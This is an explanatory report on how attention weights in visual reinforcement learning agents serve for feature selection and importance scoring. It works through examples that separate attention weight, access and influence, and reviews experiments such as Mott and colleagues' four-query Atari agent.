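# Attention for Feature Selection and Importance Scoring in Visual Reinforcement Learning

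## Visual reinforcement learning and how attention works

Visual reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act from images. The agent receives an image of its surroundings, picks an action, and then receives the next image and a number called the reward. Over many thousands of attempts, training adjusts the agent to get more reward, without telling it which action was right. Some of these agents use attention, a mechanism that gives each part of the image a weight. Researchers have used these weights to choose which parts of the image go on to the rest of the agent (feature selection) and to rank how much each part matters to its decisions (importance scoring).

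### Learning from frames and reward

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) presented the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play seven games for the Atari 2600, a games console of the 1970s and 1980s. Its inputs were the screen, changes in score, a signal that the game had ended and the list of permitted actions. With the same network design and settings for all seven games, it beat earlier learning methods on six and an expert human player on three. The researchers gave it no description of balls, paddles or enemies, so it learned which parts of the picture to rely on through training, and nobody had a record of which parts those were.

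A few terms recur throughout the field, and Echchahed and Castro define them in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The policy is the function, here a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to its action or to probabilities over actions. The return is the sum of all rewards from some moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

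The discount factor γ is a number below one. At γ = 0.99, a point earned a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point earned now. The value function gives the average return from a given situation if the agent follows its policy. A Q-value is the average return if the agent takes a particular action first and then follows its policy. An actor-critic agent learns both a policy (the actor) and a value estimate (the critic), and uses the critic's estimates to train the actor.

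DQN has no separate actor. Its network outputs one Q-value per action, and the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, though it sometimes acts randomly to explore.

### From a frame to a grid of feature vectors

DQN first shrinks each Atari frame to a greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels and stacks the latest four. A convolutional network then processes the stack using filters, which are small arrays of learned numbers. The network places a filter over one square of the image, multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixels beneath them and adds up the results. The sum is high where the square contains the filter's pattern. The network then moves the filter along and repeats the calculation.

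The first layer of DQN has 16 filters of 8 by 8 pixels, which move four pixels at a time and produce a 20 by 20 grid. The second layer applies 32 filters of 4 by 4 to that grid, moving two positions at a time, and produces a grid of 9 by 9 cells. Each of the 81 cells holds a feature vector of 32 numbers and depends on a square of 20 by 20 input pixels. Neighbouring squares overlap by 12 pixels. A weight on a cell therefore picks out a blurry region rather than a single pixel.

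DQN's next layer connects to all 81 cells and mixes them, so its outputs no longer correspond to particular places in the image. Xu, Ba and colleagues faced this problem when they built a network that writes captions for photographs, in *Show, Attend and Tell* (2015). They took their feature vectors from a convolutional layer, before this mixing, so that each vector still corresponded to a part of the picture. Attention in visual agents mostly works on a grid of such vectors. The alternative is to cut the image into patches, small squares that each serve as one input.

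A single frame also leaves out information. A still from Pong, for example, shows where the ball is but not which way it is going. *V-Simba* (2026), a paper on controlling simulated bodies from pixels, defines visual reinforcement learning as a setting where the agent has no access to the true state of the system, only to pixel observations that may not capture it fully. One remedy is to stack frames. Another is to use a recurrent network, often a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which keeps a vector of numbers called its hidden state and updates it with every frame.

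*Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) tested such a memory on games in which each screen was blanked with probability one half. In Pong, an LSTM agent that received one frame per step averaged 12.1 points, against −9.9 for a DQN that relied on stacked frames. The advantage was specific to Pong, and memory brought no systematic gain across the ten games tested this way. In every game, though, memory gives the agent a second source of information. The agent can act on something that has already left the screen, and no map drawn over the current frame will show it.

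### Attention step by step

An attention mechanism condenses the agent's feature vectors, one per grid cell or patch, into a single vector in which some cells count for more than others. Most later work builds on the version in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). That paper was about machine translation and introduced the transformer, a network made largely of attention layers.

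The mechanism needs three kinds of vector. Each cell gets a key, which serves for matching, and a value, which is the content the cell can pass on; learned matrices usually compute both from the cell's feature vector. The query is a vector of the same length as the keys, and it encodes what the network is searching for at that moment. The computation then runs as follows. Take the dot product of the query with each key, that is, multiply them entry by entry and add up. The result is large when the two vectors point the same way. Divide it by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key. Pass all the scores through the softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. Multiply each value by its weight and add up. For a single query q, with keys k and values v, the weight α of cell i and the output a are

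$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad a = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i .$$

With many queries at once, stacked as the rows of a matrix Q, and keys and values stacked in the same way, this becomes the compact formula of Vaswani and colleagues:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V .$$

A case small enough to work by hand has three cells, keys with four entries each (so √d = 2), and the query (1, 1, 1, 1).

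| Cell | Key | Dot product | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 |
| B | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 |
| C | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 |

The exponentials add up to 11.107, and each weight is a cell's exponential divided by that total. If the values of the three cells are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the output is 0.665 × (1, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 1) + 0.090 × (1, 1) = (0.755, 0.335). Cell C's dot product with the query is zero, but the cell still gets nine per cent of the weight because the softmax never returns an exact zero.

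The division by √d looks like a detail, but it changes the weights a good deal. Without it the three scores would be 4, 2 and 0, and the weights 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Dot products tend to grow with the length of the vectors, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large ones push the softmax into a range where its gradients almost vanish. (A gradient measures how the output would change if a parameter changed slightly, and training depends on it.)

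The weights of one query, laid out over the image, form an attention map. Many networks run several attention mechanisms, called heads, in parallel, and each head has its own map. The weighted sum discards position, so shuffling the cells does not change the output. Designs that need positional information add some form of coordinates to the vectors. A cell's weight sets its share of the sum but does not measure how much the action depends on that cell.

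The meaning of an attention map depends heavily on where the query comes from. In self-attention, queries, keys and values all come from the same set of vectors. Each cell has its own query, which is compared with the keys of all the cells, so a grid of 81 cells yields 81 maps and 6,561 weights per head. Getting one importance score per cell requires a rule for combining these maps. The query can also come from the agent's memory. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019), Mott, Zoran and colleagues built an agent that uses a small network to compute each query from the LSTM's state at the previous step. Each query therefore depends only on what came before the current frame, and it produces a single map of that frame.

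Attention mechanisms also differ in how they use the weights. Soft attention passes on the weighted average, as in the example above, so no input disappears entirely. Hard selection keeps some inputs and discards the rest. In the version that Xu and colleagues tried, the network draws one location at random, using the weights as probabilities. It would draw cell A about two times in three, and then pass on nothing from B or C. Another version always keeps the K inputs with the highest scores.

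Soft attention is much easier to train than hard attention. Every step is smooth, so the whole network can be trained with backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients through a network. This doesn't work for choosing the top K inputs, because a slight change in a score usually leaves the chosen set unchanged, which gives a gradient of zero, and otherwise abruptly replaces one input with another. Xu and colleagues handled their random draws with REINFORCE, which estimates gradients from samples. *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (Tang, Nguyen and Ha, 2020) kept the top K patches and searched for good parameters with an evolutionary algorithm, which doesn't need gradients.

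### The test environments

Experiments on attention in visual agents often use the same few environments, the oldest of which are Atari games. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) gave researchers an interface to hundreds of these games, and about 60 became the standard suite. High scores on them are no longer new. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) dates success across 57 games to 2020.

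CarRacing is a driving game on randomly generated tracks. The agent steers, accelerates and brakes. It gains points for each new track tile and loses 0.1 points per step, and an average score above 900 over 100 episodes counts as solving the game. VizDoom is a platform built on the first-person shooter Doom. In its Take Cover task, monsters throw fireballs and the agent can move left, move right or stay put. The agent earns one point for each step it survives, and the threshold for solving the task is 750.

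*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games with algorithmically generated levels. Researchers can therefore train an agent on some levels and test it on others it has not seen.

In the DeepMind Control Suite, agents control simulated bodies such as a walker, a running cheetah and a pole on a cart. The standard version has a fixed background. Hansen and Wang, in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (2020), train agents in this plain scene and test them with random colours or background videos. In *The Distracting Control Suite* (2021), Stone, Ramirez and colleagues vary the background, colours and camera position, separately or together. Such backgrounds and colours are called distractors because they can change without changing what the agent should do.

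### Why anyone wants to know which pixels a policy uses

A high score is weak evidence that an agent has learned what its designers intended. The original Atari console had no source of randomness, and Machado, Bellemare and colleagues point out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) that an agent can therefore do well by memorising a good sequence of actions, hardly needing the screen. Cobbe and colleagues deliberately produced something close to this by training agents on one fixed sequence of Procgen levels. Most agents became competent on the first several levels, but testing on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general. Such an agent may be responding to a spurious cue, a detail that happened to go along with reward during training, such as scenery that identifies the level. The score can't reveal this, but knowing which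 pixels drive the agent's actions might.

The same knowledge would help predict what happens when the scene changes. Tang and colleagues took agents trained on ordinary CarRacing and altered the picture without hiding anything the driver needs. One agent had learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common actor-critic method; another used a "world model", a network that first compresses each frame into a short code. They averaged 865 and 901 on the normal game. With a red blob at a fixed position relative to the car, the PPO agent averaged 855 and the world-model agent 446. With black bars down both sides of the screen, they averaged 615 and 166. One could not have predicted from the original scores which agent would fail or which changes would cause the failure.

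Changes to the background can do as much damage. Stone and colleagues trained agents on the plain control tasks and then blended unfamiliar video into the background. The best methods lost half their score before the video made up a tenth of the blend. It seems likelier that the network never learned to ignore the background, because nothing in training required it to, than that it relied on a spurious cue. A spurious cue cannot fully explain the drop, since a background that never changed in training carried no information for the policy to pick up. Policies can thus depend on pixels they have learned nothing from, which makes it harder to infer an agent's reasons from a picture.

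The last motive is to save computation, since the agent can process only a few regions if those are enough for the task. Tang and colleagues describe K, the number of patches kept, as a cap on the computation budget, because the agent needs to compute demanding features only for the K most promising patches. The saving is limited because the attention mechanism must still score every patch before it can discard any, and in self-attention the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of patches.

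## Attention weight, access and influence

Keeping only the highest-scoring patches makes sense if the scores pick out the patches that matter to the policy. In *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026) add up the attention that each area of a game screen receives and treat the total as a measure of the area's importance. But "important" can mean at least three things: that an input has a large attention weight, that information from it can reach the policy's output, or that changing it changes what the agent does. Even in a very small network, an input can be important in one of these senses but not another.

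### What the three terms mean

Anyone with access to the network can read an input's attention weight directly, without running an experiment. The weights for each query sum to one, so a patch can gain weight only if others lose it.

An input has access if any information from it can reach the policy's output. In a network with several attention layers, information from one patch can get there through another. If the first layer mixes patch C into the vector for patch B, and the last layer reads only B, then C still has access even though its weight in the last layer is zero. Horsch and colleagues, whose agent switches individual attention links on and off, count the open routes from each input to the output, including the shortcuts that carry a vector past a layer unchanged.

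Influence is how much the action probabilities, the value estimate or the return change when the input is altered, so measuring it always requires comparing results from the original input and an altered one. If the network has no access to an input, changing that input can't change the output. But an input the network can access may still have no influence, because a later step may multiply its information by zero or cancel it out.

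Many decisions need access to only a little of the screen. Horsch and colleagues call a policy sparse-dependent if it can compute the next action from a small subset of the state variables:

$$\pi(s_t) = \pi(\phi(s_t)), \qquad \phi(s_t) \subset s_t .$$

Here s_t is the state at time t, made up of variables such as patches, and φ(s_t) is the subset that suffices. The equation alone rules out very little, since φ could keep everything but one patch. A policy is sparse if, in most states, the subset is much smaller than the whole. Their example is a game in which the agent must collect a coin at the far right. Two screens from the game look very different, but the correct move in both is to go right, and the agent can work that out from just its surroundings, the coin's location and the spot to its right. The immediate surroundings are enough in a purely reactive game, while in a dense maze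 the agent needs nearly the whole picture.

The selected subset of pixels changes from state to state, so the model has to compute it for each state. One common design multiplies the image by a mask that a second network computes from the whole image. A pixel with a mask value of zero contributes nothing to the masked image, but changing that pixel could still change the mask and therefore the action.

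In supervised learning, where a network predicts a known label, this second route can carry the label itself. *Have We Learned to Explain?*, a 2021 paper on networks that select features for a predictor, shows that the selector can encode its prediction in the choice of features. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) gives the example of ice cream sales that depend only on whether the temperature reaches 25 °C. A selector and a predictor trained together can learn to use a blanked-out temperature as a code for "warm". The predictions stay correct, but the record of selected features makes temperature look unimportant on the days when it produced the sales. Under the test in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024), a selector leaks if knowing that it made the selection changes the probability of the label beyond what the selected values already reveal. A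 visual agent could do the same by keeping some patch on the left whenever it should go left, whatever that patch contains.

### Three patches, worked through

Take a policy with one attention layer and three patches, whose weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. To keep the arithmetic short, each patch's value is a single number: 0, 1 and −4. The output is the weighted sum,

$$0.7 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-4) = -0.2 .$$

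The agent goes left because the output is negative; a positive output would mean "go right". All three patches have access. The table shows two ways of removing each patch. The first sets the patch's value to zero and leaves the weights unchanged. The second drops the patch and rescales the remaining weights to sum to one.

| Patch | Weight | Value | Weight × value | Output, value set to zero | Output, patch dropped and weights rescaled |
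|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.67 |
| Second | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.40 | −0.50 |
| Third | 0.1 | −4 | −0.4 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The patch with 70 per cent of the attention contributes nothing to the sum, so zeroing its value has no effect. The patch with the smallest weight determines the action, and removing it by either method sends the agent right. Selecting patches by weight can therefore change the action. An agent that kept the top two patches and rescaled their weights would discard the third, get a sum of 0.22 and turn right, which is wrong if left was correct.

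Dropping the first patch, however, rescales the remaining weights from 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.67 and 0.33, which moves the output from −0.2 to −0.67. The first patch's large weight had been keeping the other two weights small. Ranked by how far dropping each patch moves the output, the first patch comes first (0.47, against 0.42 for the third and 0.30 for the second), whereas zeroing put it last. The action stays the same, but only because this agent's choice depends on just the sign of the output. If it instead went right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−output)), dropping the first patch would cut that probability from 0.45 to 0.34.

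Both rules are valid, but zeroing measures what a patch's content contributes while the weights stay fixed, and dropping also counts the patch's effect on the other patches' weights. The result also depends on the replacement value. Replacing the first patch's value with the average of the three values, −1, instead of zero lowers the output to −0.9. Painting the patch black in the image would have a different effect again, because it would change the patch's key as well as its value, and changing the key would change all the weights.

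An influence score means little unless the reader knows how it was computed. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found that 26 existing explanation methods all work by removing features and measuring what changes. The methods differ in how they remove features, which model output they measure and how they summarize the results as a score. Some forms of removal are incomplete; blurring, for instance, removes fine detail but leaves large, smooth objects such as mountains in place. This report later covers the specific formulas researchers have applied to trained agents and the dispute over whether attention weights track influence in practice.

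### Influence on the action, the value estimate and the return

The choice of output matters more for an agent than for an image classifier, because an agent's actions have consequences. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) separates influence on the action, on the return and on the estimate of the return. In its example, a self-driving car follows road signs to a destination. The car loses one point per move and earns ten for reaching the destination. The sign at the first junction influences the action but not the return. It points right, but an equally long route to the left also reaches the destination, so hiding the sign can change which way the car turns while the return stays at 8. The sign at the second junction influences both, because a wrong turn there takes the car off the map. The return is 9 with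 the sign and averages 4 if the car has to guess.

Beechey and colleagues measure influence on the return by hiding information from the agent in one state and letting it follow its normal policy everywhere else. Any change in return must then come from what the agent did in that state.

A feature's influence on the value estimate can differ from its influence on the agent's behaviour and on the return. In noughts and crosses, every game ends in a draw when the agent and its opponent both play perfectly. The expected return is therefore zero from every position the agent reaches, and an accurate estimate is always zero. In one position, the opponent has two in a row and the agent must block. The opponent's two squares influence the return most, because an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block, but no square influences the estimate, because it never varies. The same three researchers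 had already argued in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) that scores computed for a value function do not explain an agent's behaviour or its performance.

In a visual DQN agent, an image patch that raises every Q-value by the same amount changes the estimated value but not the chosen action. In an agent whose actor and critic share an attention layer, a patch may receive attention weight because the critic uses it. A map of the shared weights doesn't show whether the actor or the critic is responsible.

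The road sign example also shows a problem with removing one input at a time. Suppose the car turns right if it sees either a right arrow or "10 miles". With only one of them hidden, it still turns right, so each looks irrelevant, yet with both hidden it can only guess. Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing credit among players, deal with this by adding the inputs in every possible order and averaging each one's gain. The arrow raises the probability of turning right from 0.5 to 1 if it is added first and changes nothing if it is added second, so its score is 0.25. The distance gets the same score.

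Even this depends on how one fills in the hidden inputs. Take a function that returns its first input and never uses the second. If the two inputs are correlated and one fills in the first, when it is hidden, with a best guess based on the second, then the second has a nonzero Shapley value, as Beechey and colleagues point out. An input the function never accesses can thus have a positive importance score because it carries information about other inputs. Filling in hidden inputs independently avoids this, but can produce combinations that never occur, such as a game screen with two players on it.

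### Attention as a form of feature selection

Statisticians were selecting features long before researchers added attention to game-playing agents. *Feature Selection* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2016) groups the methods by their relation to the learning algorithm. A filter scores features from the data alone, for instance by their correlation with the label, and discards those with low scores before training starts. A wrapper trains a model on different subsets of features and keeps the subset that performs best. There are 2^d subsets of d features, or about 2.4 × 10^24 for the 81 cells of DQN's grid, so practical wrappers search only a fraction of them. An embedded method learns which features to use while it trains the model, usually through a penalty that pushes many coefficients to zero or close to it.

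Attention in a visual agent is classed here as an embedded method, because training adjusts the scores and the policy together. Tang and colleagues' evolutionary search somewhat resembles a wrapper method because it judges whole agents by their game scores, but it searches over the parameters of the scoring mechanism rather than lists of patches. Li and colleagues distinguish feature selection, which keeps some of the original features, from feature extraction, which combines them into new ones. Soft attention creates a new feature when it takes a weighted average of 81 vectors, so only hard selection is feature selection in the strict sense.

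The older methods mostly choose one subset of the inputs and keep it. That can work well. In *Sequential Knockoffs for Variable Selection in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a treatment policy for sepsis patients that used three of 47 recorded variables had a higher estimated return than one that used all 47. Those variables, such as urine output, mean the same thing for every patient. But a pixel may show the ball in one frame and empty space in the next, so a fixed subset that always includes the ball has to cover everywhere the ball might go.

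*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced instancewise feature selection, which picks a new subset of features for each input. In one of the paper's artificial datasets, each example has ten features, and the first determines whether the label comes from features two to five or features six to nine. A fixed subset must keep nine features, while five are enough for any one example. For a classifier, a subset is sufficient if the label has the same probabilities given the subset as given the whole input. The sparse-dependent policy applies this idea to agents, with the action in place of the label. Attention is instancewise because the network computes new weights for every frame.

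### Pixels, patches, objects and channels

Scores also depend on the unit being scored. Single pixels are a poor unit because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. Vandenhirtz and Vogt (2025), in *From Pixels to Perception*, show that an evenly spaced mask can hide 80 per cent of an image's pixels and leave a classifier's performance much the same. That mask is highly selective by pixel count, but it does not show which parts of the image the classifier needs. They also object to soft masks because dimming a region may hide it from a human viewer while leaving its information in the pixel values, where the classifier can still access it.

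Patches are large enough for removal to have an effect, but their borders don't follow the image's content. One patch may contain half an enemy and a piece of wall, and its single score covers both. Vandenhirtz and Vogt select irregular regions that follow the image's edges. Whole objects can also be scored. Echchahed and Castro describe a method that selects the task-relevant objects from those outlined by a segmentation model. These scores are easy to interpret, provided the segmentation model found the object.

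A ranking can reverse when attention weights are added up by object instead of compared cell by cell. Suppose one of the 81 cells contains the ball and has a weight of 0.2, and the other 80 show background and have 0.01 each. The ball's cell has twenty times the weight of any other cell, but the background as a whole has 0.8, four times as much as the ball.

A channel is a whole layer of the input, such as one colour or one of the four frames that DQN stacks, so a channel's score covers every position in that layer. For stacked frames, the score can show that the agent relies on the oldest frame, perhaps to judge speed, but not where in that frame the useful information is.

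### One frame or many episodes

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) separates explanations of a single action, a sequence of interactions and a whole policy. An attention map describes a single frame, so researchers often average maps over many frames to describe the policy, but averaging can hide what matters most. For example, if a patch has a weight of 0.9 in the one frame in a hundred when a fireball crosses it and 0.01 in the rest, its average is about 0.019. A patch of wall with a constant weight of 0.05 would rank well above it.

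Positive and negative scores can cancel out completely when averaged. In the road-sign example, the distance on the sign lowers the value estimate by 0.25 when the car is far from its destination and raises it by 0.25 when the car is near. The car visits the two junctions equally often, so the average is zero, even though the distance affected the estimate at both. Averaging absolute values would avoid this but would lose the direction of the effect.

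Influence on the return is further complicated because changing an action also changes the frames that follow. A driving agent that can't see the road for one frame will probably recover, since the next frame shows the road again. If the road stays hidden for the whole episode, the car may leave the track within seconds, and the agent then faces scenes it rarely saw in training. Hiding the road for the whole episode gives a much larger measured influence, but part of it reflects how badly the agent drives in those unfamiliar scenes.

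## Soft attention inside the agent

In the three-patch example, the attention layer was the whole policy, but real agents place it between a convolutional network and the layers that choose an action. *Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network* (Sorokin, Seleznev and colleagues, 2015) added such a layer to DQN. The agent's convolutional network turns one greyscale frame into a 7 by 7 grid of 49 feature vectors, each with 256 numbers. A small network scores each vector based on the vector itself and the LSTM's previous hidden state, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. The LSTM receives only the weighted sum of the vectors, and a final layer computes the Q-values from the LSTM's output.

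The results varied widely from game to game. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, shoots at fish and has to surface for oxygen, the attention agent averaged 7,263 points against DQN's 1,284, with half as many parameters. In Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, it averaged 11 points against DQN's 241. An LSTM agent without attention scored only 72 in Breakout, so the LSTM probably explains part of the drop. Sorokin and colleagues suspected that they had trained the LSTM on sequences that were too short, but lengthening them from four steps to ten did not bring the agent up to DQN's level. The weighted sum may also have lowered the score because it discards position, and a Breakout player needs to know where the ball is relative to the paddle.

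They also tried hard attention, which drew one of the 49 locations at random. It scored below the soft version in four of the five games, and in Seaquest the agent never learned to surface.

### An agent with four queries

Mott and colleagues built an agent whose weighted sum can include information about position. It starts with a "vision core" of two convolutional layers and a convolutional LSTM, a recurrent layer that keeps a grid of memory vectors instead of a single one. For each frame, the vision core outputs a grid of 27 by 20 cells with 128 numbers in each. The agent uses 8 of these numbers as the cell's key and the other 120 as its value. It then appends the same 64 fixed numbers to both the key and the value. These 64 numbers, called the spatial basis, encode where the cell is.

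The spatial basis consists of products of waves, one running down the grid and one running across it. For the cell in row i and column j of a grid with height h and width w, one of the 64 numbers is

$$S_{ij} = \cos(\pi u i/h)\,\cos(\pi v j/w),$$

where u and v are the frequencies of the two waves. There are four even and four odd waves in each direction, which makes 8 × 8 = 64 products. Slow waves separate the top of the screen from the bottom, and faster ones separate cells that are close together.

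The queries come from a second, ordinary LSTM with 256 units. A three-layer network takes this LSTM's state from the previous step and outputs 288 numbers, which make four queries of 72. Each query produces its own attention map A and its own "answer" a:

$$\tilde A^n_{ij} = \sum_{l} q^n_l K_{ijl}, \qquad A^n_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\tilde A^n_{ij})}{\sum_{i',j'}\exp(\tilde A^n_{i'j'})}, \qquad a^n_c = \sum_{i,j} A^n_{ij} V_{ijc}.$$

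This is the attention formula of Vaswani and colleagues without the division by √d. K and V are the keys and values with the spatial basis attached, n indexes the queries, l indexes the entries of a key, and c indexes the entries of a value.

| Quantity | Size |
|---|---|
| Colour frame | 210 × 160 × 3 |
| Output of the vision core | 27 × 20 × 128 |
| Keys with spatial basis | 27 × 20 × 72 |
| Values with spatial basis | 27 × 20 × 184 |
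| Queries | 4 × 72 |
| Attention maps | 4 × 27 × 20 |
| Answers | 4 × 184 |

The four answers contain 736 numbers, about one per cent of the 69,120 in the vision core's output, and have no spatial layout. The LSTM receives them along with the queries, the previous action and the previous reward, and its output determines the action probabilities and the value estimate. The attention layer is a bottleneck because visual information can reach the action only through it.

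A query has 8 entries for content and 64 for position. If the position entries are zero, the weights go to any cell whose features match the content entries, such as a cell containing an enemy, and the last 64 numbers of the answer give its location. Mott and colleagues call this a "where" question. If the content entries are zero, the query selects a fixed place, and the first 120 numbers of the answer describe what is there. Most queries can use both kinds of entry, for example to search for enemies in the top left corner.

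Comparing how much content and position contributed to each cell's score showed which one dominated. In the racing game Enduro, one head covered the horizon and then followed cars by their content once they appeared. Another relied mostly on position and covered the road just ahead of the player's car.

Some attention heads gave high weight to empty places. In Space Invaders, two such spots moved with the player's ship, one on each side, and the ship moved away when a bullet reached one of them. Mott and colleagues call these spots trip-wires. They argue that methods that alter the image and watch for a change may miss when an agent bases a decision on the absence of a bullet, whereas an attention map can mark the empty spot.

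### The scores and the choice of query

Mott and colleagues trained one agent for each of 57 Atari games and reported human-normalised scores, a scale on which random play gets 0% and a human player 100%. Their agent's median score was 407.1%, compared with 284.5% for a feedforward baseline without memory or attention.

The attention agent also failed badly in some games that the baseline had mastered. It scored 12.3% against the baseline's 5,885.2% in Chopper Command, 2.1% against 151.9% in Battle Zone, 0.7% against 307.4% in Tennis and 0.6% against 178.9% in Kangaroo. But it far outscored the baseline in Amidar (1,138.9% against 50.9%) and Berzerk (1,844.3% against 39.8%).

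These differences cannot be attributed to attention alone, because the baseline also had a deeper convolutional network and lacked both of the attention agent's memories. A second baseline had an LSTM, but it is a poor comparison because its median was 45.0% and it scored 2.0% in Pong, where the feedforward agent scored 118.1%.

A more controlled experiment on seven games changed only the source of the attention weights. One variant used learned queries that stay the same in every frame. The other had no queries and computed each weight from the length of the cell's key vector.

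| Game | Queries from memory | Fixed queries | Key length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 903.6% | 225.7% | 547.5% |
| Asteroids | 541.1% | 88.0% | 126.4% |
| Berzerk | 1,153.9% | 285.3% | 334.1% |
| Enduro | 274.7% | 274.8% | 274.5% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 414.3% | 198.4% | 199.6% |
| Seaquest | 28.2% | 1,435.9% | 49.4% |
| Space Invaders | 3,512.8% | 1,798.1% | 2,395.2% |

Queries from memory gave by far the best score in five games. Mott and colleagues count Enduro as a sixth win, but the final scores there are nearly equal. They explain the reversal in Seaquest by saying that enemies appear in a regular pattern, which would leave little need for memory. But the same design scored 546.5% in Seaquest in the 57-game comparison, nearly twenty times its score here. If two training runs of one design can differ that much, the reversal may just reflect variation between runs. The five wins are more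 convincing because they all favor queries from memory.

### Three tests of the maps

The other experiments tested whether the regions with high weight drive the agent's actions. In the first, Mott and colleagues pasted an extra fish into the Seaquest image. It came from the left at the start of an episode, which never happens in the real game. The attention weights followed the fish, and the submarine moved towards it and fired. Because the fish existed only in the picture, the shot had no effect. The submarine turned away, then turned back and fired again.

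The test shows that the fish influenced the agent's actions, since the researchers added nothing else. It also counts against the idea that the agent had memorised when and where to shoot. But the test covers only one sequence, with a familiar object in an unfamiliar place. It doesn't show whether objects with little attention weight also influence the actions, because the researchers didn't paste in an object that the attention ignored.

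The second test removed the low weights, which could still have a large combined effect, since 500 cells with a weight of 0.001 each would make up half of the total. Mott and colleagues set every weight below a tenth of the map's maximum to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one and let the trained agent play on. Over 15 runs per setting, the agent's score was 88% ± 11% of the original in Breakout, 89% ± 13% in Ms. Pac-Man, 116% ± 29% in Seaquest and 98% ± 12% in Space Invaders.

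Mott and colleagues conclude that performance does not degrade. Their results are consistent with that, but also with a loss of a fifth in Breakout. The threshold is also fairly lenient. A head that spreads its weight evenly over the screen keeps all its cells, and some heads were quite diffuse. In the three-patch example, the patch that decided the action had a seventh of the largest weight, so it would have been kept. The test therefore supports ignoring the dimmest parts of a map, but it does not show that the brightest remaining cell matters most.

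For the third test, Mott and colleagues blurred one spot of a frame at a time and measured how much the action probabilities and the value estimate changed. In Ms. Pac-Man, the spots that changed the action probabilities lay around the player and coincided with one head's map. The spots that changed the value estimate lay further along the paths through the maze, where another head's attention was concentrated. Of the three tests, this is the most direct comparison of attention weights with influence. It also suggests that some heads serve mainly the policy and others mainly the value estimate. However, the evidence is a set of pictures, with no measure of how closely the maps agree or in how many frames. They also note that the maps "do not necessarily tell the whole story of decision making".

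### Where on the screen a weight belongs

A feature cell's receptive field is the square of pixels it depends on. In the two-layer DQN described earlier, it measured 20 by 20 pixels. A later version of DQN has a third convolutional layer and a grid of 7 by 7 cells, and its receptive fields measure 36 by 36 pixels, about 18 per cent of the frame. Neighbouring fields start only 8 pixels apart, so a pixel in the middle of the frame lies in the receptive fields of 25 of the 49 cells. If that pixel belongs to the ball, the network may be able to detect the ball from any of the 25, and a high weight could fall on a cell centred well away from it.

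Researchers often draw an attention map by stretching the grid over the frame. That adds a second error, which Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, worked out for a convolution with filter width L and stride S on an image of width W. For a pixel at offset l within the receptive field of cell m, counting cells from zero, the distance between its true position and its position on the stretched map is

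$$D = mS\left(1-\frac{1}{r}\right) + l\left(1-\frac{S}{L\,r}\right), \qquad r = 1 + \frac{S-L}{W}.$$

DQN's three layers behave like one convolution with L = 36 and S = 8. With W = 84, r is 2/3 and the formula reduces to D = 2l/3 − 4m. At the centre of a receptive field, where l = 18, the error is 12 pixels for the first cell, zero for the middle one and −12 for the last. Each cell is a 12-pixel square on the stretched map, so near the edges of the frame the map places cells a full square too far outwards. If the stride equals the filter width, r is 1 and the error disappears.

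Pham and Cangelosi also point to shifted highlights in the maps of Mott and colleagues, such as one in River Raid to the left of a fuel tank. The formula explains little of these shifts, because a grid of 27 by 20 cells is possible only if the network pads the edges of the image, and with padding the stretched map is off by just a few pixels.

Overlap and memory are more likely causes. Each of these cells depends on 36 by 36 pixels of the current frame, and the convolutional LSTM passes information from cell to cell at every step. Over eight steps, a central cell can receive information from an area 164 pixels wide, which is wider than the screen, so it can hold information about an object that was elsewhere on the screen. The attention layer restricts which cells the policy can read, but only after the network has mixed information from different parts of the image.

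### Modules added to standard networks

Other researchers added a small attention module after the convolutional layers of a standard agent. These modules usually multiply each cell's features by a weight and pass on the whole grid, without summing it into one vector. Later layers still receive every cell in its original position and can amplify features that the module scaled down, so the module limits the information available to them far less than a bottleneck does.

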